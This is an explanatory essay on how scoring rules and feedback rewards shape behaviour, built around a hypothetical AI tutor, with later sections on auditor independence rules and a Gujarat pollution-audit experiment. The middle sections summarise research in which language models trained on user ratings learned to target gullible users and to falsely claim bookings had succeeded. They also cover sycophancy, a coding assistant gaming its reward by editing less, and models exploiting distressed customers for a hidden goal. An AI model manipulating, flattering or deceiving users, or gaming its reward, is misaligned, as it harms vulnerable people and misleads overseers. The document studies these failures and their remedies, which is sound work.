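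A scorer that combines several measures can change which kind of effort raises a person's score most. In an example from *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), an hour of study adds 2 marks to a student's test and 2 to their homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the grade and an hour of study adds 2. If the test and homework each count for half the grade, an hour of study still adds 2 marks, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. When marks rise in proportion to effort, studying adds the most whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

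If study had added only 1 mark to each, no weighting would have worked. The student could have replaced an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and had 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If some rule that never penalises higher marks can produce the desired mix of effort, so can a weighted sum. The designer still has to know how much each kind of effort adds to each mark.

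Study can also become more attractive over time, because skill lasts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) examines people who face a series of levels instead of one test. If β is how much they value the future and γ is how much of their skill they keep, both below 1, the effective cost of improvement falls from *c* to (1 − βγ)*c*. With both at 0.7, the cost of study in the tutor example falls from 0.08 to about 0.04 per point, which is below the cost of gaming. A sequence of linked certificates could then encourage learners to study where a single test could not.

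### Scores for people who can improve

Some recent work assumes that people can respond only by getting better, and finds that this makes accurate scoring easier. Suppose learners can't memorise answers but can gain up to 12.5 points by studying. Any pass mark from 60 to 72.5 then produces no errors, because everyone who reaches it has the skill and everyone who started with the skill can reach it. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Learning with Improvements* that a scorer can therefore achieve zero error with a cut-off that is only roughly right. If people didn't respond, the cut-off would have to be exact, and a limited sample is almost never enough to find the exact value.

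Cautious scorers have an advantage when people respond to a score by improving. A learner who narrowly fails can study and pass, but if the pass mark is too low, some learners will stop studying before they have the skill. Attias and colleagues tested this idea by simulating improvement on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Cautious models sometimes made more errors at first, but their errors fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as the people they had rejected improved.

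A scorer can have zero error, though, and still demand extra effort from people who were already qualified. Sharma and Sun (2025), who extended these results to noisy data in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, note that this effort does not count as an error. Milli and colleagues would count it as social burden. With a pass mark of 72.5, a learner who starts at 60 must put in as much effort as the certificate is worth to them, and the tutor still has zero error.

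Shrivastava and colleagues consider responses that only partly improve people. They find that, with a single score, the most accurate cut-off lies between the naive one and the gaming-proof one, or between 60 and 80 for the tutor. They assume that someone who raises their score to 70 becomes as likely to have the skill as people who scored 70 all along. This is plausible when learners raise their scores by studying, but not when parents raise a score by buying books that go unread.

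### When the scorer also coaches

In these models, people mostly find their own way to a better score. A tutor can show them how, which changes the effort each route takes. Suppose the tutor's reward depends on how many learners pass. A learner at 50 needs ten more points, which take 0.5 units of effort by gaming and 0.8 by study. The tutor therefore does best by recommending gaming, and a learner who wants only the certificate has no reason to object. The tutor also knows which answers earn marks. If its tips cut the effort of gaming to 0.02 per point, learners can gain up to 50 points that way, and everyone who starts at 10 or above can reach a pass mark of 60. Raising the pass mark would no longer solve the problem, because it would have to be 110 on a 100-point test to shut out the gamers.

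A tutor rewarded for real skill could use the same knowledge to design better lessons. If those lessons cut the effort of studying to 0.04 per point, studying would take less effort than unaided gaming, and everyone starting at 35 or above could reach 60 by learning. Among the 1,000 learners, this tutor would give 250 people a skill they lacked, whereas the tutor rewarded for passes would certify 500 people without the skill.

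Lending offers a close parallel. Algorithmic recourse means telling people who receive a bad decision what they could change to get a better one. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model a lender that scores people, recommends changes and then retrains its model on the people who made them. The lender recommends the action that maximises

predicted score after the action − (1/κ) × cost of the action,

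where a larger κ leads to bigger changes. This formula includes the action's effect on the score but not its effect on the borrower's ability to repay. If opening dummy credit cards is a cheap way to raise the score, the lender will recommend it. After retraining, the cards count for less, and the borrower has paid for advice that no longer works.

Avasarala and colleagues address this by training the scoring model on estimates of how each recommended action would change both the borrower's features and their repayment. In tests on real and partly synthetic credit data, this reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. They also prove that retraining stabilizes if κ is below a certain limit, so that guarantee may not hold for a more persuasive coach. The model is still trained for accuracy, so any improvement in borrowers' finances is a by-product.

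A good reason to let a scorer give advice is that people may not know the scoring rule or which kinds of effort build the skill, and a coach who knows both can save them wasted work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds this lack of knowledge to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, develops methods for setting targets within people's reach and for choosing which role models to show them. In the tutor example, studying to 60 takes more effort than a learner at 40 can give, but the learner could reach an intermediate certificate at 50 with an effort of 0.8.

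Advice works best when someone also checks for cheating. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models users and institutions adapting to each other over time. Institutions that advised rejected applicants could bring about full improvement, but the model assumes they also detected any cheating that followed the advice. When most institutions accepted people who faked their features, unqualified users stopped improving and went back to faking because it was easier. A tutor rewarded when its learners pass has little reason to check them for cheating, much as a teacher judged by results may be tempted to inflate marks.

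### Disclosing one rule and applying another

A coach also has to decide how much of the rule to reveal. In the paper that introduced the game, Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. Secrecy can also hurt the scorer. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that if the scorer assumes people know the real rule, small differences between that rule and the one they imagine can cause large errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds that withholding the current rule can also backfire when people infer it from earlier ones.

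Full disclosure isn't always best either. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies scorers that reveal a set of possible rules and privately choose one of them. A tutor does something similar when it publishes an accurate syllabus but keeps the questions secret.

A scorer might instead disclose a false rule. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, consider an institution that shows people one model and makes decisions with another. People respond to the disclosed model, and the institution's error depends on how well its private model predicts them afterwards. The institution can also be honest and use the same model for both, so the best pair of models never has a higher error than the best honest model, and often has a lower one.

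One of the paper's examples is a bank whose applicants have either a favourable or an unfavourable feature. Suppose, with numbers chosen to fit the paper's formula, that 70% of the favourable group and 30% of the unfavourable group would normally repay, and that disclosing a model that exaggerates the difference pushes the groups' repayment rates further apart. If the bank honestly discloses the model it uses, the model with the lowest error forecasts 75% and 25%, while 72.5% and 27.5% actually repay, giving a squared error of 0.20. If the bank instead discloses a model that forecasts 100% and 0%, repayment moves to 75% and 25%. If it used those forecasts itself, its error would rise to 0.25, but if it privately forecast 75% and 25%, its error would fall to about 0.19.

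The private forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the bank has gained accuracy partly by making applicants with the unfavourable feature less likely to repay. The bank does this steering through what it tells people about the score.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also tested whether an institution's own fear of being caught would protect people. They added a penalty, the deception cost, that grows with the gap between the two models. In simulations of product pricing and of borrowers responding to a credit model, a mild penalty left a large gap, and a penalty strong enough to close it reduced the institution's revenue or accuracy. An institution that sets its own penalty has good reason to keep it mild, so the researchers call for outside regulation. In the tutor's case, a regulator would need to compare what the tutor tells learners about the test with how it marks their answers.

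## What AI systems learn when their reward depends on people they can change

The bank that disclosed one model and used another had to decide to mislead its applicants, but a system that learns from its own results can end up influencing people without anyone deciding that it should. The tutor's forecast settled at 0.5 under retraining but went to 0 or 1 under trial and error, though only the learning method differed.

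Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, supplied terms for this difference. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it encounters. A news feed can change its readers' interests or drive some readers away. An AI tutor could improve its forecasts by losing the learners whose results are hardest to predict. Some shifts are welcome, such as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

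An incentive to cause such a shift is "present" if the shift would improve the system's score. It is "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. It is "pursued" if the trained system actually behaves that way. The tutor's incentive to discourage learners was present because the steering term was negative. Retraining hid it because a new forecast can't change the records of a past class, but trial and error revealed it. The tutor might not have pursued it if the classes had been too small for the developers to notice the difference in error.

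### Two small tests and a news recommender

Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a system will almost certainly pursue any incentive the tests reveal to it. In one, a model guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the second number, but lets the model predict the first number exactly in the next round. If the first number has a variance of 1, this lowers the total squared error by about 0.75 per round. Ordinary training never produced this strategy, which counts as passing the test. It adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, and the benefit comes only in the next one.

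In the other test, a model plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. A model that counts only the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

Adding population-based training, an outer loop of selection, changed the results. This method runs many copies of a model side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and slightly varies the settings that control how each copy learns. Every copy still learned only from the current round, but a copy that happened to cooperate later earned more reward, so selection kept and copied it. With large populations, models often failed both tests, and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

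Judging only the latest round did not prevent the problem, since models failed even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it tends to start the round in a better position. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, was misled by the same correlation even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A developer who scores the tutor only on this term's forecasts could have the same problem, because this term's learners may already have spent last term with it.

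The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the models through separate copies of the environment, so that when a model invests in one copy, the next model there gets the benefit. For the tutor, this would mean moving each version to a different school every term. Context swapping returned the results of both tests nearly to ordinary levels, although with ten models and selection after every round, the models still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method hides an incentive to change people rather than rewarding a system for keeping them as they are. Krueger and colleagues prefer hiding the incentive in many cases, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

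The remedy failed in a more lifelike simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news articles and learned to predict clicks. Putting an article in the top position for one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With selection among 20 copies of the network, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection changed their users more than equally accurate ones that had not. Below 60%, they changed users less, so perhaps only a fairly good predictor can exploit its influence. The simulation was designed to make interests drift, so the experiment shows that selection increased the drift but not how large it would be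 in real life.

Companies run a similar outer loop by hand. They show several versions of a product to different users in an A/B test and release the version with the best figures.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Four years later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested language models whose reward came directly from the users they were talking to. In each of four settings, a language model simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

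| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
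| Politics | Asks a question that gives away an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held many conversations. They treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad. The updated model then held the next round of conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

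In those runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy, where many people value hearing a hard truth. The researchers therefore mixed "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, with users who did not. The model could read background notes on each user's age, job, history and character. These implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It also treated two users differently when they differed only in their character traits. The effect remained when the notes no longer described gameable users as gullible.

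An example with invented rating changes shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that encourages everyone loses 2.88 points per user on average, so training would discourage that behavior. A model that encourages only the gameable 2% gains an average of 0.06 points per user, and nothing in the reward offsets that small gain.

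The model doesn't need to sort users perfectly for targeting to increase its reward, either. Suppose it recognises 80% of gameable users and wrongly picks out 2% of the others. Then 1.6% of all users are harmed and reward it, while 1.96% are harmed and punish it, so targeting doesn't increase its reward. If the model gets better at judging people and wrongly picks out only 1% of the others, the second figure drops to 0.98%, and targeting does increase its reward, even though the reward rule hasn't changed. The intervention does the harm, but the model uses its classification to choose whom to target, so more accurate assessment can give it a reason to manipulate users that it didn't have before.

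The model in this experiment inferred gullibility from the notes without ever writing down a score for it, so deleting explicit vulnerability scores would not have protected anyone. An AI tutor can make similar inferences from a learner's file. If the file shows that a learner hates criticism and always gives five stars after praise, a reward based on ratings favours telling that learner that the work is finished. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its reply. It can then exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

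### Remedies that worked in some places

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the model being trained could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the veto worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming success, and the model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In the therapy and political settings, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

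Standard tests gave little warning of the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than before on toxicity or sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily), and when 2% of users were gameable, their scores did not differ from the original model's. In therapy conversations, adding safety examples improved the test scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place. The models' written reasoning was more revealing than their messages to users. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but it often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit. If an AI tutor had the same problem, an examiner who tested it with a few typical learners and read only its replies would probably pass it.

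The evidence has clear limits. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful action then had a good experience, which raised their ratings. Williams and colleagues defend the experiment as showing what could emerge, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. Most importantly, the researchers built the gameable users' weakness into the simulation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether real people reward this kind of influence, a question that later work has partly answered.

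### What happened with real users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

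User feedback influenced both the training and the decision to release. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but A/B tests suggested that users liked the model, and OpenAI released it. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, adds that this version was chosen because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against it.

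OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and does not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. The episode is still good evidence that ratings can push a major product towards flattery, but it doesn't show whether the model targeted anyone. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but the experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest a risk, because a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from changing someone.

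In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart from users of the Meta AI chatbot, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared the resulting chatbots on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28%, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

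The chatbot also learned to say goodbye first, because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This influence is mild, and the researchers noticed it because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye looks ridiculous. An AI tutor rewarded by ratings at the end of a lesson might learn to stop just after an easy success, which would look like good teaching.

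Tricks may work less well on software developers. The company Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that 2.3% more of the assistant's edits stayed in users' code and 3.1% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The assistant also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that each such trick amounts to a bug report, since real users who want to get something done are unforgiving. This argument is persuasive for code that either runs or doesn't, but weaker where the user can't see the failure, as with the invented bookings, or enjoys it, as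 with flattery.

### Do people reward what changes them?

An AI system has an incentive to change people only if the change raises its reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattery changes people and whether they rate it more highly, using randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to flatter them or not. Those who talked to the flattering version judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, but doing so would reward the chatbot for shifting people's judgement of themselves.

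User ratings can reflect harm that users have noticed, but users who have been successfully deceived can remain satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and showed signs that this had gone against their own values. But it remained above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

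These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Training also doesn't necessarily pass the bias on. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer, to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. This didn't change the rate of harmful replies much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but a reward like this also does nothing to prevent manipulation.

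*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), casts more doubt on the simple account that human ratings teach models to flatter. It examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this came from cases where agreement was right. When a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where recruited annotators from five countries choose. How strongly ratings reward flattery therefore depends a good deal on who gives them and what they are asked to judge.

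Still, something in later training does make models give in to users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models with only the initial training on text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did so. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may be only part of the cause.

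### Current models already have the skill

Giving a model more information about a user makes the problem worse, even without new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so tailoring replies to the individual does not explain the whole increase. But the profile had the largest effect, and a personal tutor would keep such a profile.

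*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The study tested 15 models as a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the assistant cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

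To test whether models were exploiting the weakness itself, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as that the customer had plenty of money. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for theirs. Customers who said they knew little were, if anything, exploited less than knowledgeable ones. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the goal, so a capable model need not behave this way.

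These models followed an instruction, whereas those of Williams and colleagues found their targets through reward. None of these published experiments has shown a model learning from real users' ratings to pick out the vulnerable ones. But the models already have the ability, so training would only have to reward its use. An AI tutor whose operator earned a fee for each certificate would have both the incentive and the information to pick out vulnerable learners, since learners tell a tutor about their exam nerves and money worries to get help.

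## Why auditors may not advise the firms they audit

A tutor whose operator earns a fee for each certificate has a conflict of interest much like an auditor's. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Investors rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it, so an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client. The conflict gets worse if the auditor also sells advice. An audit firm that has valued a company's property must check its own valuation, and it risks losing consulting fees as well as the audit fee. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other services.

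### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

IESBA, the international board that sets ethical standards for accountants, publishes a code that more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), names the five threats that accountants must look for under the code. They must then ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find each threat acceptable. All five threats have some equivalent in the AI tutor.

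| Threat | What could bias an auditor | Nearest equivalent for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Income from the client, or shares in it | A fee or training reward that rises with the pass rate |
| Self-review | Checking work that the auditor's own firm did | Marking answers that the tutor taught |
| Advocacy | Having argued the client's case to others | Recommending the learner to employers |
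| Familiarity | A long or close relationship with the client | A stored profile of the learner |
| Intimidation | Pressure, such as a threat to change auditors | A learner who keeps disputing the mark |

The threats of self-interest and self-review apply to AI almost unchanged. A model has no financial interests of its own, but the operator who chooses its reward does, and training strengthens whatever raises that reward. Self-review is a problem because an AI tutor that teaches a wrong formula will probably mark the same formula as correct. An auditor might hide such a mistake out of embarrassment, whereas the tutor would repeat it. A second copy of the same model would probably repeat it too, so it would make a poor examiner even if it had never interacted with the learner.

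Advocacy carries over only if developers give the tutor something to advocate, such as writing references for its learners.

AI models don't face familiarity and intimidation the way auditors do. A model doesn't grow fond of a client over the years or worry about its career. It can still become too agreeable when it has a user's profile, or drop an answer when the user objects, but these problems are easier to fix in software than in people. An operator can clear the scoring model's memory before each test and send appeals to another reviewer, whereas an audit firm that replaces a partner loses what the partner knew about the client.

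### What American law forbids

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars the auditor of a public company from selling that company eight kinds of service:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and opinions on whether a price is fair
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management or personnel functions
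- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

The board that oversees auditors can add to this list. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, put the bans into its auditor independence rule in 2003. The first five bans don't apply when the auditor clearly won't have to check the results of the work, which shows that they are meant to stop auditors from checking their own work. The last three have no such exception, because the services they ban would make the auditor the client's manager, dealmaker or advocate.

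Auditors may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. The Act also made lead audit partners hand over to a colleague after five years, and it put the audit committee in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

The SEC is reviewing these rules. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has denied any plan to weaken them, according to *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026). But Hohl also said that one company's chairman had complained of having no choice of auditor, because only the largest firms can audit a multinational and the independence rules had excluded the alternatives. According to CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), the SEC will first update its guidance, then work with the audit oversight board to align the two bodies'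 rules. After that it may revisit its own rules, but it won't propose a new one before 2027.

### Does selling advice make audits worse?

The evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits is weaker than these bans might suggest. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied the first fees that US companies had to disclose. Companies that bought more nonaudit services from their auditors made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgement. They were also more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. Both can be signs that managers have manipulated the figures.

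Studies of other outcomes found less evidence that consulting harms audits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined companies in financial distress and found that auditors with higher consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might not survive. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Corrections had no clear link with fees for financial systems or internal audit, two services that Congress had banned. They were somewhat more common among companies that paid their auditor for unspecified services, and less common among those that bought tax advice from their auditor. *Are Auditors Compromised by Nonaudit Services?* (Francis, 2006) reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence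 that non-audit services had caused audits to fail.

The result for tax advice fits the main argument for letting auditors advise, which is that advisers know the client better. Someone who has worked through a company's tax affairs may notice an error in its accounts that a stranger would miss. A tutor who has seen hundreds of a learner's answers has a similar advantage over an outside examiner who sees one paper. But the result may instead reflect careful companies buying more tax advice, and nobody has tested this by assigning consulting fees to companies at random.

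These studies also count only the errors that someone later finds and corrects, so if an auditor and client successfully hid a problem, the audit would count as a good one. The average effect of consulting fees may well be small, but these studies can't rule out rare and serious failures like Enron. Even an effect of zero wouldn't show that auditors are independent, because an auditor who sells no advice still depends on the client for the audit fee.

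### Separation inside the firm

Britain has tried to change incentives within audit firms. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* recounts that after several large companies failed in the 2010s, the competition authority identified conflicts of interest from the sale of other services, and a parliamentary committee criticised firms for treating audits as loss leaders. A firm that charges little for an audit to win consulting work has a strong reason to keep the client happy.

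The remedy was "operational separation", which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, introduced in 2020 for the four largest firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) sets out the terms. Each audit practice has its own profit and loss account and a board with a majority of independent members. At least 75% of its revenue must come from audit work. Neither side of the firm may subsidise the other in any lasting and material way, and auditors earn nothing for sending business to the consultants. When auditors need a tax or valuation specialist from the rest of the firm, they pay what an outside supplier would charge.

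The audit and advisory sides of a firm still share a brand and infrastructure. Supporters see this as an advantage because auditors need the advisory side's specialists to do good work. *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020), from Tax Research UK, objected that it made no sense to demand separation without breaking up the firms. The objection has some merit, since losing a client still hurts the firm that both sides belong to. Other rules limit what a firm can sell to the large companies and banks it audits, so internal separation is not the only safeguard against firms auditing their own work.

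FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) reported that the transition had ended. In July 2026, FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) judged all four firms "materially compliant" for their 2025 financial years. The regulator is now testing a lighter routine, in which it fully reviews two firms each year while the other two confirm their own compliance. The separation is voluntary. In January 2026 the government abandoned a planned law that would have let a new regulator design the separation and, as a last resort, split the firms. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warns that the FRC's progress could slip back without legislation.

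The FRC credits operational separation with better audits and a clearer focus on audit culture. CPIA, which relies heavily on feedback from the firms, also considers it a success but says its effect is hard to isolate. New quality standards, tougher supervision and heavy investment arrived in the same years. Problems with independence remain. FRC inspectors found something to criticise in 36% of the 2025–26 inspections that covered ethics and independence, down from 53% a year earlier. These figures include smaller firms that never had to separate.

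For the tutor, the British approach would mean separate budgets and managers for teaching and certification, with outsiders overseeing the certifiers. This would remove the pressure to pass learners to sell courses, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken formula that both departments had taken from the same model.

### The Gujarat experiment

Clients still pay their auditors under both the American bans and the British separation. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else pays. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and recommends ways to reduce them.

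Gujarat's audit system already had safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Three former chairmen of the SEC had recommended compulsory rotation for American auditors, but it did not prevent false reports in Gujarat. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing the figures.

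The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half (233 plants) had audits on new terms for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a few weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
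- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A one-in-five chance that an audit will be checked is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the checks are independent, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has only an 11% chance that none of them is checked.

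Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants on the old terms, where auditors had not expected checks. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 56% of the engineers' readings, so 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

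Under the new terms, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the second year, and they reported more violations where the plant wasn't paying them, so the change did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

Plants on the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants on the old terms. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the average reduction also depends on extreme readings from a few plants on the old terms, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Even so, more accurate assessment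 changed plants' behaviour without any extra advice, because the regulator could act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed, though there are some clues. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when pay for accuracy began, and those who had recently had a backcheck became more accurate even at plants still audited under the old terms. The parts probably also depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing figures if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment.

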